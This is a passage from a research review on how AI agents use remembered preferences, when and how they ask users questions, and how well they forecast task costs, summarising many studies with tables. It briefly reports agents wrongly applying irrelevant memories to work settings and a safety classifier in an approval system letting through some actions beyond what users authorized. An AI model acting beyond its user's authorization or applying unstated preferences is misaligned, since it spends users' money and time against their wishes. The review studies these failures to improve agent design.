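| Impatience | 8.1% | 48.4% | 6.5% | 89.7% |
| Frugality | 6.8% | 53.0% | 2.4% | 92.2% |
| Love of simplicity | 4.8% | 47.9% | 6.8% | 75.5% |
| Comfort with risk | 6.4% | 48.9% | 3.8% | 82.1% |
| Self-reliance | 9.2% | 51.9% | 5.3% | 75.6% |

Across all eight models, 38–83% of the settings became worse with trait memories, compared with 5–12% with neutral ones. The user really was impatient or frugal, but the models wrongly treated a habit from private life as an instruction for professional work.

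These are worst-case figures, because the researchers repeatedly rewrote the scenarios to make GPT-5.2 fail, and some of the memories used the same words as the tool's settings. When they paired the memories with unrelated scenarios that shared none of these words, the effect fell to 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. The results show that agents can make this mistake, but they don't measure how often agents do so in ordinary use.

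Dabas and colleagues also chose tasks in which the worse setting was clearly wrong. Real cases are harder to judge. If the shop owner always books the cheapest flight, an agent should treat this as some evidence that he wouldn't want to pay $30 a month for a faster server, though he may be frugal on holiday and willing to spend more on his business.

The models rarely asked a question to resolve the conflict. In a version of the impatience scenarios where they could reply in words, six of the seven models listed asked for clarification in 1% to 10.5% of runs, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 32%. More capable models won't necessarily solve the problem. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) found that, in one of its settings, more capable models were worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, perhaps because they attend more to everything in their context.

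Two simple remedies helped only partly. Instructing GPT-5.4 to judge the relevance of every memory and ignore the irrelevant ones reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%. A separate filter removed every misleading memory from the original scenarios, where private and professional life had nothing in common. But on 50 harder cases, it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. In one of these cases, the agent was planning a meal, and the relevant memory was that the user follows the ethics of Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues against eating meat.

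### Stale choices, defaults and group averages

Evidence from the right kind of task can still be out of date. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the owner's circumstances have changed enough since his five choices that the agent should return to even odds. The 94% then falls to 80%, and a question about the checkout page adds about 2 points instead of 0.65, which makes asking worthwhile again. In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, a user who once wanted vegetarian recipes may ask for high-protein meals after taking up fitness. The models were less accurate on preferences that had changed. Huang, Du and Lan split each developer's sessions at random rather than by date, which assumes that preferences stay the same.

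An agent can also mistake a default for a choice. Suppose the product preselects the fast option, and both speed-minded and thorough users leave it selected without thinking on 80% of tasks. Speed-minded users then end up with the fast option 96% of the time and thorough users 86%. A user who ends up with it on four tasks out of five has only a 31% chance of being speed-minded, because the one time he switched to the thorough option is stronger evidence than the four times he left the setting alone. An agent can't account for this if its records don't distinguish a selected option from an untouched one.

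The behaviour may not reflect the user's own preferences. Jiang and colleagues include conversations in which the user tries out a hypothetical example or pastes in someone else's message, because chatbots often attribute the content to the user. In the shop, an employee might use the owner's account to approve risky changes.

Stereotypes affect the agent's inferences through its starting odds. Suppose a user is an accountant, and the agent assumes that only one in five accountants prioritises speed. If he picked the fast option on four of five serious tasks, the agent ends up 78% sure that he prioritises speed. If the tasks were trivial, it ends up only 21% sure, barely above the 20% it started with. The less informative the history, the more the group average determines how the agent treats the person. Jiang and colleagues found that models were less accurate when users' preferences ran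 against the stereotype for people like them.

Starting from an average can work. In Huang, Du and Lan's test, guidance drawn from all developers worked at least as well as personal guidance. But the shared guidance was based on how developers worked with coding agents, which is much more closely related to the task than a person's profession, age or nationality.

### Letting the user see and correct the inference

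Users can't correct an inference they don't know the agent has made. In Dabas and colleagues' scenarios, the inferred trait affects a setting inside a tool call, where few users would look. Some designs make such inferences easier to find. Hedwig has a command that displays the preferences it has stored. When a developer adds a rule, Hedwig shows how it has interpreted the rule and asks for confirmation before saving it. The developer can later withdraw a permission for one file without losing the rest. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) recommends letting users store, update and delete what an agent has learned. Huang, Du and Lan add that an explicit request should always take precedence over an inferred preference.

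Dabas and colleagues found that memory systems often removed a preference's context and stored the preference as a general instruction. Neither the owner nor the agent can tell from the note "Prefers speed" that the preference came from trivial tasks. "Chose the fast option for four typo corrections in March" is longer, but anyone can see that it has little to do with the checkout page. Storing the evidence with the preference seems a sensible remedy, though the researchers didn't test it.

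Users may also disagree with a memory system's designers about which uses of memory are welcome. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore collected users' judgements of replies that used memory in different ways and trained a model to predict those judgements. The paper covers replies rather than actions, but developers could collect the same kind of judgements about an agent's plans.

The agent can also ask once to confirm an inference before relying on it. At 94% certainty, asking adds 0.65 points to one task, which doesn't justify a 1-point interruption. But if the answer applies equally to two such tasks, asking adds 1.3 points, and over ten it adds 6.5. Confirming an inference is therefore worthwhile at much higher levels of certainty than asking about a single task, provided the answer does apply to the later tasks.

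*Ask Now, Use Later* tests whether agents seek this kind of reusable information in early sessions. Each later task depends on one fixed rule, and the paper acknowledges that real preferences may conflict, change or depend on context. Priorities usually depend on context, so an agent asking someone to confirm a priority should specify where it would apply. The agent might ask the owner, "You chose the fast option for your last few small fixes. Should I do the same for changes to the checkout page?"

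Checking with the user first can't catch every mistake, because an agent that is confident in an outdated preference has no reason to ask. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore combines questions before acting with corrections afterwards. In tests on handling objects and online shopping, questions reduced early errors, corrections helped agents recover when the user's preferences changed, and using both worked best. The user may not notice a wrong priority, so the agent should also state its inference in its report: "I kept this short, as you did with your last four fixes. A full investigation would take about three days."

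## What questions cost the user

In the checkout example, whether the agent should ask depended on c, the loss from interrupting the owner. We set c at 1 point, and Dong and colleagues also chose their own values. Studies of people give a better idea of what c has to include, but none measures it in units an agent could use directly in the calculation.

### Interruptions at work

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) had 48 people, most of them German university students, play a personnel manager answering emails after a holiday. Each person worked through three sets of 12 emails. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question that the participant had to answer at once. The questions were about personnel, like the emails, in one of these sets and about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for a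 party, in the other.

| | No interruptions | Same topic | Different topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure (1–20) | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

People finished their emails faster when the supervisor interrupted them, without making more errors. These times exclude the interruptions themselves, so they don't show that interruptions save time overall. Mark and colleagues suggest that people work faster and write less to make up for the time they expect to lose, and that this causes more stress and takes more effort. A company that measured only the shop owner's output might therefore conclude that an agent's questions did him no harm.

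Questions on the same topic as the emails were about as stressful as unrelated ones, although workers in an earlier field study had described same-topic interruptions as helpful. An agent's question about the checkout page may therefore add stress even when the owner is already working on his website.

The experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Few agents ask a question every two minutes, and participants worked too briefly to show whether people adapt. The supervisor's questions also didn't help participants with their own work, whereas a good question from an agent improves a result the user wants.

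Later evidence from real offices is only correlational. *The Cost of Email Use in the Workplace* (2016) followed 40 information workers for two workweeks with computer logs, biosensors and daily surveys. The more time people spent on email, the less productive they felt and the more stressed they were, partly because they found it harder to focus. But a stressful week can also lead to more email, and reading email differs from answering an agent's questions.

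### Charging for more than the number of questions

Researchers usually measure the burden an agent puts on its user by counting questions. If the checkout agent asks, "Which payment provider do you use?" when the answer is in the code, it wastes the owner's time. Yet that question counts the same as "Would you pay $30 a month to cut the wait from 3 seconds to 2?", which only the owner can answer.

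Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, therefore calculate a user-attention cost:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the question is to read and answer, from 0 to 20, and v is how worthwhile the question is, from 0 to 10. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assigns both scores. It assigns a high v only if the answer is missing from the conversation, no tool can supply it, the task needs it and the user can provide it. The model is given the conversation up to the question but not the reply, so a question can't score higher because it happened to get a useful answer.

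Every question costs between 1 and 3 units. If the judge gave the $30 question 16 for readability and 8 for value, it would cost 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. The question about the payment provider, with scores of 16 and 0, would cost 2.2 units. A conversation's cost is the total for its questions, excluding exchanges that company policy requires, such as identity checks.

To check the measure, Zhang and colleagues had two professional annotators compare 120 pairs of conversations. In the 60 pairs with equal numbers of questions, the annotators judged the higher-cost conversation more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties. The value score alone predicted their answers almost as well, at 73.6%, but reading effort predicted only 57.3%, close to chance. Needless questions seem to tire people more than awkwardly written ones, though the pairs differed little in reading effort, so the comparison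 could easily have missed its effect.

The annotators agreed much less with a simple count of questions. When one conversation had more questions than the other, they found it more tiring overall in only 62.5% of their answers.

### What a limit on questions saves and loses

Zhang and colleagues then tested eight models on customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company, and on a shopping task. The models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4.6, Grok 4.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B. A simulated customer opened with a vague request and gave further details only when the agent asked. Most of the missing details were facts or fixed requirements. In the shopping task they also included price limits, but the shopper had already set these and never had to weigh price against quality.

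The researchers compared agents that could ask freely with agents that had an interruption budget, a hard limit on optional questions per task. They measured reward, which is the task score out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Attention cost saved | Reward | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
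| 2 | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| 1 | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| 0 | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |

The last column is a fairer measure than the fourth, which makes small question budgets appear to lose little reward. Even an agent that never asks keeps 72% of the reward, because it can complete many tasks without help. Asking without a limit adds 14 points over never asking, and an agent with one question gains only about half of them.

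Whether a limit on questions is worthwhile depends on how much the user values their attention. A limit of three questions loses 2.8 points and saves about 1.6 units of attention per task, so a user who would give up 1.8 points to save one unit does equally well with or without the limit. Zhang and colleagues call this the break-even valuation, and it is about 2 points for all three limits. A limit is better only for users who value a unit of attention more than that.

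In the same comparison, agents with no question limit asked 0.94 more questions per task than agents limited to three. If we treat a point as one more success in a hundred tasks, users answered about 34 extra questions for each additional success. A shop owner probably wouldn't do that to get the right colour of envelope, but might to avoid losing a day's orders. Nobody has measured how many extra questions real users would accept for one more success.

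The savings shrink from 36–73% to 17–38% if we also count each exchange that company policy requires as one unit. Customers have to read these too, and there were more than three per task. On the shopping task, a limit of three questions even increased the demand on users' attention by 10%. Agents had averaged only 1.28 questions without a limit, and telling them they could ask three apparently encouraged them to ask more.

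Extra questions can also interfere with the agent's work. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports that on airline and retail tasks, average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate limit on questions, then levelled off or fell as the limit increased. It attributes the plateau or decline to redundant exchanges, which clutter the conversation and disrupt the agent's reasoning. The missing information in these tasks was again mostly factual.

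### Why it is hard to make agents ask less

Telling the agent to ask sparingly saved less of the user's attention. Zhang and colleagues' prompt warned that every question takes up the user's time and told the agent to ask only when it could not proceed otherwise. It reduced attention cost by just 16% and lowered reward by 2.4 points.

Agents ask fewer questions when the prompt describes the user as busy, as they did in the test by Pu and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved the most when the user was waiting to answer, but each question then contributed the least. However, the test's description of a busy executive would be a bad one to copy for priorities, because the agent was supposed to interrupt only if going ahead would cause "a factual failure" and otherwise make a reasonable assumption. An agent following it would never ask the shop owner about a monthly budget, since renting a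 server he finds too expensive is not a factual failure.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted the value-of-information calculation into a gate that reviewed the agent's clarifying questions. It allowed a question if the answer was expected to raise the probability of the most likely interpretation by more than about 0.27. Attention cost rose by 4% instead of falling, and reward fell by 2 points. The threshold was too easy to pass, because 82% of the best available questions in a sample from three GPT models met it. The gate also often replaced a draft question instead of blocking it.

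A stricter gate reduced the number of questions but chose them badly. With a threshold of 0.5, three GPT models asked 1.73 questions per task instead of 3.40 and scored 4.2 points lower than agents with a simple limit and the same attention cost. Among the questions the gate approved, its estimates of their value did not correlate with the judge's.

The gate estimated how much an answer would reduce uncertainty, not how much it would improve the outcome, so these results are weaker evidence against the original formula than they might appear. They still show how easily an approximation can lose the benefit of the theory.

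### Checking questions against memory

A limit controls how many questions an agent asks but not which ones, so Zhang and colleagues added a review step. Before the agent asks an optional question, the same model compares the draft with a stored record of the user's answers and the tools' results. The model then approves the question, replaces it with a better one or blocks it.

With the same limits, having the model review its questions with a record reduced the attention required from users by another 13% and lowered reward by 0.8 points. The review removed 20% of the questions that the judge rated 4 or below for value, but only 5% of those rated 8 or above. When the model reviewed its questions without a record, it removed good and bad questions alike and got a lower reward than agents that used the same amount of attention without any review. On the telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra kept asking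 for phone numbers that customers had already given.

On the shopping task, the review often mistook the options listed on a product page for the shopper's preferences. It might block a question about waist size because the page listed the available sizes, although the page couldn't show which one the shopper wanted. An agent working on the checkout page could make the same mistake if it found three server plans in a price list and concluded that it didn't need to ask about the budget.

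Zhang and colleagues changed the rule so that the agent had to give a specific reason for each block, such as an earlier answer from the shopper. With three GPT models, this raised the shopping reward from 40.0 to 45.2. In early tests on retail customer service, the same change seemed to lower the reward, so they used it only for shopping.

Attention cost also leaves out the questions an agent should have asked, so an agent that never asks gets a perfect attention score. Each shopping request left about seven requirements unstated, and agents with no limit uncovered only 31% of them.

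### Some models ask much better questions

With no limit on questions, GPT-6 Astra asked an average of 1.6 on the telecom tasks and gained 31.9 points over never asking, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5. That is about 20 points per question for GPT-6 Astra and 1 for GPT-4.1, so the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how much it learns from them. GPT-6 Astra's customers also had to deal with about 12 exempt messages per telecom conversation, a category that includes required troubleshooting steps.

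The best limit on questions therefore depends on the model. For a user who values a unit of attention at 3 points, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B did best with two or three questions, and the other five models did best with one. A limit may therefore become too high or too low when the owner switches to another agent.

All of these results come from simulated users and depend on how talkative the user is. In a smaller test with GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the memory review raised reward by 11.7 points when the customer gave only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points under the benchmark's original instructions for customers. Limiting questions saved attention in both cases. In a separate test on web research, where the user held up to 20 clues, limits saved only 16% of the user's attention and lowered the score by 3.1 points.

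The evidence on burden is even weaker. It comes from two annotators who read finished conversations and didn't have to stop work to answer an agent. Their judgements support a larger penalty for needless questions, but they can't show that one unit of penalty represents the same burden for a bored customer as for a shop owner with a queue at the till.

### Several agents and one person

The owner may have one agent working on the checkout page, another ordering stock and a third preparing a sales report. Even if each asks a reasonable number of questions, together they might interrupt him all day.

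Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this situation mathematically. They separate the burden of receiving a question from that of answering it, and add a penalty for each period that a task remains unfinished. While waiting for a reply, the agent can do other work or look for the answer in old records. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question, so the user has been interrupted but doesn't have to answer.

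Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the user's old messages, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. At some point it is better to ask. The starting probability is often low when the agent is looking for a priority, because old messages seldom contain a decision about the same tradeoff.

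In the model, an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask sooner, because the owner can reply while it continues. No rule that ranks each question by its own task alone always gives the best order, because answering one agent makes the others wait. In simulations with three or four tasks, a method that estimated how pairs of tasks delay each other lowered total costs by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules. The researchers set all the costs themselves and assumed that every answer was correct. They treated missing facts and unstated preferences alike, so the results don't show how much harder it is to answer questions about priorities.

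### Less checking after a question

A question can also change how carefully users read what comes next. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this with 180 people who used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a car. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each question offered two options with a benefit and a drawback, so this is one of the few experiments in which real people answered questions about tradeoffs.

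Each participant saw three recommendations. Two of them broke one of the firm requirements stated at the start.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better, but they were also more likely to accept a bad recommendation, especially when the fault was in an area they had been asked about. Participants accepted 60% of those faulty recommendations, compared with 43% when the fault was in an area the questions had not covered. For example, in one scenario the user needs a smart lock fitted within a week, and the assistant asks whether they want to install it themselves. The faulty recommendation respects the answer but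 takes two weeks.

Part of the difference probably comes from better recommendations rather than from the questions themselves. The assistant followed people's stated preferences when it had asked for them and chose at random when it hadn't, so people who got no questions had more reason to request changes. Participants named the actual fault in 30% of faulty recommendations after questions and 38% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

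The shorter reading time is useful when the recommendation is right, although it doesn't include the time spent answering questions. When the recommendation is wrong, the user has spent that time and is also less likely to catch the error. Even after the owner says he would pay $30 a month, the agent should point out that moving to the larger server will take the live shop offline for an hour.

### Approval fatigue

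People may also stop reading prompts when they see too many. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts. Over time, many stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

At a 93% acceptance rate, users refuse about one prompt in 14, so each prompt usually achieves little and users have little reason to read the next one closely. This doesn't prove that they have stopped reading, since a careful user would also accept most prompts if most of the actions were harmless. Anthropic gives no figure for how many harmful actions users let through.

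Anthropic's response was to let a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, approve most actions in the user's place. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Anthropic says this is a clear improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably a step back for those who check every action carefully. Someone who approves everything without reading probably belongs with the first group. (Claude Code's approval modes are a matter for the section on user settings.)

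Permission prompts and questions about priorities both take up the user's attention. A permission prompt, such as "May I restart the payment service?", usually appears when the agent has already chosen an action, and the user can only accept or refuse that one action. A question about priorities, such as "Is a faster page worth three days of work?", affects which actions the agent will consider at all, so the agent should ask it before settling on a plan.

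An approval is also weak evidence of a priority. If the owner allows the agent to rent the larger server, he may think it is good value, or he may have assumed it was necessary because the agent proposed it. The prompt didn't show him the free alternative. If he refuses, the agent can't tell whether he objected to the price, the risk or the timing.

For the same reason, a classifier can replace many permission prompts but few questions about priorities. It can check an action against rules and what the user has said. The rules may permit both fixing the slow query and spending three days on the payment step, but no safety rule can determine which one the owner would prefer.

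Developers should probably keep permission prompts visibly separate from questions about priorities. A user who has already clicked "approve" 50 times that day may do the same when the next box asks him to commit to $30 a month. This is a guess based on the approval figures, not a measured effect, but it is a good reason to remove needless permission prompts before adding questions about priorities.

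## How to put a tradeoff to the user

Suppose the agent working on the checkout page asks, "Do you want a quick fix or a thorough one?" The owner can't give a useful answer, because he doesn't know how long a thorough job would take, what it would cost or what it would find. If he imagines an extra hour, he may say "thorough", even though he would never agree to three days.

Vague wording can make a question not worth asking. In the earlier example, the agent was 70% sure that the owner wanted the quick pass, and asking added 3 points if his answer was always right. If vague wording makes his answer wrong 30% of the time, asking adds only 0.84 points, which is less than the 1-point penalty for interrupting him.

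A better question offers concrete options, each with a price, a time and the risk that would remain. After ten minutes of measurements that change nothing, the agent could write:

"One database query causes most of the delay. I can fix it in about an hour at no cost, and I can undo the change if it causes trouble. The page should then load in about 3 seconds. Renting a larger server would take ten minutes and cut the load time to 2 seconds, but would cost $30 a month. Reworking the payment step should cut it to 1 second, but would take three to five days, and a mistake could lose orders. I suggest the query fix. Would you prefer one of the others?"

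The owner now only has to judge whether a faster page is worth $30 a month or several days of work, which he can relate to his sales. The range of three to five days also shows him that the time estimate is uncertain. The recommendation lets him answer in a word, but it should come after the options because some people will accept it without reading the rest.

### What users can answer

Most of the evidence on how to word questions comes from tests where the agent is missing facts. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studied which questions help a coding agent most. GPT-5 rewrote 500 software issues, leaving out one to three kinds of information each time, and an agent attempted 700 of the rewrites. Its success rate fell from 43.8% on the full issues to 23.7% on the rewrites.

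They then fitted a model to predict success from the kinds of information present, and used Shapley values to measure each kind's influence. A Shapley value is the average change in the prediction from adding one kind of information, across all combinations of the others. The table compares each kind's share of the total influence with what two models asked about. CLARITI is a small model the researchers trained to ask better questions.

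| Missing information | Share of influence | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the fault | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

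Error information, such as a trace of where the program crashed, probably matters most because it narrows down where the agent has to look. The researchers call this ranking only indicative because the confidence intervals overlap. They also argue that people don't usually leave out the information that matters most, but the paper gives two conflicting figures for the share of badly underspecified issues that lack error information, 65% and 33%.

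A question about important information is still useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to have four features:

- They ask for something the user can share, such as an error trace, rather than the order in which internal components run.
- They ask for a precise value. A user can say which Python version is installed, but not which would be "optimal".
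- They ask for as little as possible, such as a ten-line script that shows the fault, instead of a description of the whole system.
- They ask about something the user can do or observe, such as running a test and copying the output.

Success levelled off or fell as the models asked more questions, and a smaller share of the questions were answerable. The researchers suggest that useless exchanges hinder the agent, the same explanation as for the airline and retail tasks. This is plausible, but the models chose how many questions to ask, so they may have asked more about the harder issues.

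CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, was trained to ask questions that are specific to the issue and not already answered in it, and to prefer answerable questions about information likely to affect the result. A separate coding agent then attempted 250 issues. It solved 22.4% with no questions, 35.6% with answers to GPT-5's questions, 36.8% with answers to CLARITI's, and 41.6% with the full issue. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions and GPT-5 asked 5.1. CLARITI recovered 75% of the success lost to missing information, and GPT-5 recovered 69%. The paper also reports that CLARITI reached 88% of the full-information result, a figure that includes issues the agent solved without help.

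The reason the training worked is less clear. Without the reward for answerable questions, success dropped to 24.4%, which the researchers take as proof that unanswerable questions do harm. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, which seems too small to explain a 12-point drop in success. GPT-5 nano had a similar share, 33.9%, and its questions raised success to 29.6%.

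The advice to ask for something small and concrete should also apply to questions about priorities, but the researchers' measure of answerability wouldn't work for them. Only the owner can say whether a faster page is worth $30 a month to him, but the measure would count that question as unanswerable because a bug report wouldn't contain the answer.

### Whether agents can price the options

The owner can answer the better question only if the agent's figures are roughly right. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models inspect 500 software issues and predict how many tokens they would use to fix each one. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by the token. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also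 used more than twice as many tokens on the prediction as on the task, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many on the prediction as on the task.

People's sense of how hard a task is doesn't help much in predicting how many tokens an agent will use. Of the issues that experts thought would take a developer under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour. Even across four runs on the same issue, an agent's highest token count was, on average, about twice its lowest.

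*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether forecasts improve once the work is under way. An agent first attempts a task while the researchers record what each turn uses. For every turn except the last, they then show the same model the record up to that turn and ask how much more it needs to finish. The model must give a lower and an upper limit or say that it can't finish within the budget. Because the forecasts are made after the run, the tokens they use don't count toward the task's total.

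The four kinds of task were Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; questions that need several searches; software issues from SWE-bench; and a simulated warehouse business with limits on money, time and storage space. The researchers recorded 64 runs per model on SWE-bench and 128 on each of the other tasks. The table shows how often the true remaining amount fell within the model's range when the task was achievable.

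| Model | Software issues | Search | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.3% | 23.1% | 46.4% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 36.5% | 45.1% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44.3% | 21.4% | 36.0% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.5% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 17.3% |

Most of the ranges missed, usually because they were too low, and optimistic misses outnumbered pessimistic ones in all 20 combinations of model and task. Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at forecasting, with a correlation of about 0.35. Forecasts changed as the work went on but did not always improve. In the warehouse, the models often predicted storage use better than a simple projection from use so far. For money, the projection was often just as good, so an agent could leave that calculation to a few lines of code.

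The models were also slow to recognize failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and changed their minds mainly in the last fifth of the run. Stopping at the first forecast of failure would nevertheless have saved a lot:

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms, as a share of forecasts on successful runs |
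|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

A single false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded, and the researchers report that stopping early lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings don't count the tokens used to forecast at every turn, and they were close to zero on the short search tasks. When an agent with a user to consult forecasts failure, it can report what it has found and ask whether to continue, instead of abandoning the task.

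Training improved some forecasts much more than others. On Sokoban, a small model's accuracy at predicting whether it could finish rose from 25.5% to about 90%, but only 47% of its ranges contained the true amount. After the same kind of training, 78.5% of ranges contained the true amount for warehouse costs, and none did for software issues. Ranges can also contain the true amount simply because they are very wide. One version learned to give ranges that did so more than 90% of the time, but their midpoints were typically off by 170%.

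An agent can estimate a task's cost more accurately after a cheap trial run. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five software tasks, varying the task description and effort level. Predicting a task's costs from the other four tasks gave a median error of 161%. After one low-effort run of the new task, which cost 11 cents, the error fell to 36%. To cover the true cost in 90% of cases, he had to multiply the prediction by 1.9. A careful agent that expected to spend $10 would therefore quote "about $10, possibly $19". The multiplier comes from only five tasks, so other agents would need their own.

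The trial run was a full attempt at the task, so it is better done on a copy of the shop than on the live one. It may also finish the job, and the agent can then ask whether a more expensive attempt is worthwhile. In Smékal's tests, maximum effort cost between 3.6 and 6.5 times as much as low effort. On four of the five tasks, the agent succeeded in at least 98% of runs across all levels of effort, so the extra spending can't have raised its success rate much on those tasks.

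These studies measure forecasts of cost and involve no users. They don't test whether an agent can predict what a longer investigation would find or how much risk would remain, which the owner also needs to know. When Bai and colleagues compared runs on the same issue, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest and then levelled off. An agent that offers a "thorough" option should therefore say what it expects the extra work to find, and which of its figures are guesses rather than measurements.

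### When to ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured how an answer's value depends on when the agent gets it. The researchers took 84 underspecified tasks from LHAW and inserted the missing information at a fixed point in each run, between 10% and 90% of the way through. The agents couldn't ask for it. The table shows how often an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks with online tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains software repairs.

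| Missing information | Never given | Given at 10% | Given at 50% | Given at 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

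Early answers helped most, especially answers about the goal of a short task. On software repair, even an answer 90% of the way through was better than none, contrary to the claim in the paper's abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

Agents that could choose when to ask usually asked late. In a test on simulated office tasks, with 100 sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, first asking halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

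Almost all of this evidence concerns facts and fixed constraints, not priorities. Asking about priorities early prevents more wasted work, but the agent can describe the options accurately only after it has looked into them. The best time to ask depends on the kind of choice.

Asking everything at the start interrupts the user only once, and it works for priorities the user already has in mind, such as tonight's deadline or a rule against touching the live shop. The test of CLARITI supports a single early round of questions when the questions are about facts. A question about the payment step would be premature at that point, because the agent doesn't yet know that the step is slow.

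If the agent asks when the choice arises, it can give the user real figures. But by then the user may be away, and the agent may have already spent hours on one approach. To spend less time waiting for an answer, the agent can first do any work that all the acceptable options need, or ask while it still has other work to do.

When an agent presents a plan for approval, the user can see the consequences together before the agent commits to it. The plan must include at least one real alternative, because otherwise approval doesn't show what the user would have chosen. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* reports mixed results that only partly support showing plans, and it did not compare plan approval with the other three ways of timing a question.

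The agent can also state an assumption and keep working. In the earlier case, where it is 70% sure that the owner wants a quick pass, suppose that reading a one-line note loses him 0.2 points. If he reads it in time, he corrects a wrong assumption before it does any damage. Ignoring the effort of writing the correction, the note is better than a question if the chance that he reads it in time is above about 73%. That chance seems realistic if he is at his desk during an hour-long fix, but not if he is serving customers during a ten-minute server rental.

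For the checkout page, it makes sense for the agent to start by asking only about limits that affect the investigation, then take measurements without changing anything, and present the options before spending money or starting the payment work. If the query fix is free and easy to undo, the agent can tell the user it is going ahead with that fix while it waits for an answer.

### Preferences that form during the exchange

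Even with good figures, a user may have no settled preference until he sees the options. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method that can help, called generative active task elicitation (GATE). A language model interviews a person by asking open questions or inventing borderline cases for the person to judge. In tests on content recommendation, moral judgement and checking the format of email addresses, the answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves. People also said the exchange raised considerations they had not anticipated. These tests concerned what people wanted from a model's decisions, and no agent was spending their money or time.

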